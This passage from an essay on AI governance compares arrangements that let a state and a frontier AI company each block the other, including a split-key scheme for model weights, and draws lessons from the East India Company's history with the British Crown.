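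In the joint-consent formula, the model mainly affects s. A state that can't easily seize a company has less power to pressure it, so the company's refusal matters more. The same protection would also shelter a company that deserved seizure. The host government could still regulate the company and prosecute its executives, which might be enough in ordinary times but might not be if a founder were weeks away from a decisive lead.

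Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. If there were one, governments could subsidise it, hold back its competitors and exempt it from antitrust law, which he thinks might give it a longer lead. That arrangement would remove the rivals that now limit every AI company and give the state and the company strong reasons to protect each other.

### Who can block whom

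An arrangement amounts to joint consent only if each party can block the other. Most arrangements tried or proposed in the United States give the state more power over the company but do little to help the company resist the state.

| Arrangement | Can the state block the company? | Can the company block the state? |
|---|---|---|
| The 2026 early-access framework | In practice, over releases | It can withhold a model, but risks punishment |
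| A golden share like US Steel's | Yes, over a list of decisions | No more than before, and it has more to lose by refusing |
| A stake like Intel's | No, because the state votes with the board | No more than before |
| A 5 percent stake | No | No more than before |
| Sanders's fund | Yes, over shareholder votes, if the founders lose their extra votes | Yes, over shareholder votes |
| A state laboratory run by a contractor | Yes, it can replace the contractor | Only until the state finds another contractor |
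| Open global investment | Yes, through regulation | More than before, because seizure is harder |

Soft nationalization can give a government the use of a model without the duties that might come with owning it, such as answering public requests for the company's records. If the company gets favourable rules in return, it also faces fewer competitors. Neither the government nor the company then has much reason to expose the other.

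A technical design might do better than a legal one. Two officers must turn their keys at the same time to launch an American nuclear missile. Similarly, engineers could encrypt a model's weights and split the key so that neither the state nor the company could load the model alone. If the key expired every week, either party could stop the model by refusing to renew it. Bostrom mentions a related idea in which several countries host the hardware and could together disable it.

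Such a system would have serious weaknesses. Someone with access to the machines could try to copy the weights while the model was running, and chips designed to prevent this have had security flaws. A state with an army could also seize the other half of the key, or the people who know it. But it would have to do so openly, whereas it can make demands of a company in a private letter.

### The East India Company

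The East India Company, discussed above as a company that came to govern a weak state, also shows what can happen when a company and its own government gain more from helping each other than from refusing to.

In 1600, Queen Elizabeth I gave the East India Company a monopoly on English trade with Asia. The Crown got customs duties and loans, and the company got protection from competitors at home. It used some of its profits to keep that protection. A parliamentary inquiry in 1695 found that it had spent large sums on bribes, and its former governor, Sir Thomas Cooke, was imprisoned in the Tower of London.

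Parliament tried competition in 1698 by chartering a rival to the East India Company, whose backers had agreed to lend the government £2 million. The old company bought a large share of the new one, and the two merged in 1709. The merger restored the monopoly, and the government kept the loan.

After the East India Company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes, the British government wanted a share. From 1767, the company paid it £400,000 a year, so the government also profited from taxes that continued through the famine of 1770. Parliament looked closely at the company's finances only in 1772, when the company asked for help to avoid bankruptcy and had to open its books to parliamentary committees. The next year, Parliament gave the company a £1.4 million loan and passed a law that let it sell tea in the American colonies more cheaply than local merchants could, and colonists threw some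 of that tea into Boston harbour.

The loan came with the first law to regulate the company's rule in India, and in 1784 Parliament set up something like joint consent. The company's directors kept control of its trade and most appointments, while a government Board of Control supervised its wars, diplomacy and taxes. From 1813, the directors needed the Crown's approval to appoint a governor-general, and either could recall one. In 1844, the directors recalled Lord Ellenborough against the government's wishes.

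On paper, this is the rule that the arithmetic supports, since it takes two parties to approve a powerful appointment and only one to end it. The 1784 law even called conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". Yet the company conquered most of the subcontinent over the next 70 years. One reason was that a letter from London could take six months to arrive, so a governor-general could fight and win a war before anyone there could refuse. Lord Wellesley greatly extended the company's territory between 1798 and 1805, and it kept most of it after London replaced him.

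The other reason was that both parties usually benefited. Conquest brought the company revenue and gave the government an empire. Indian taxpayers bore much of the cost of the wars but could not vote for Parliament or help choose the company's directors.
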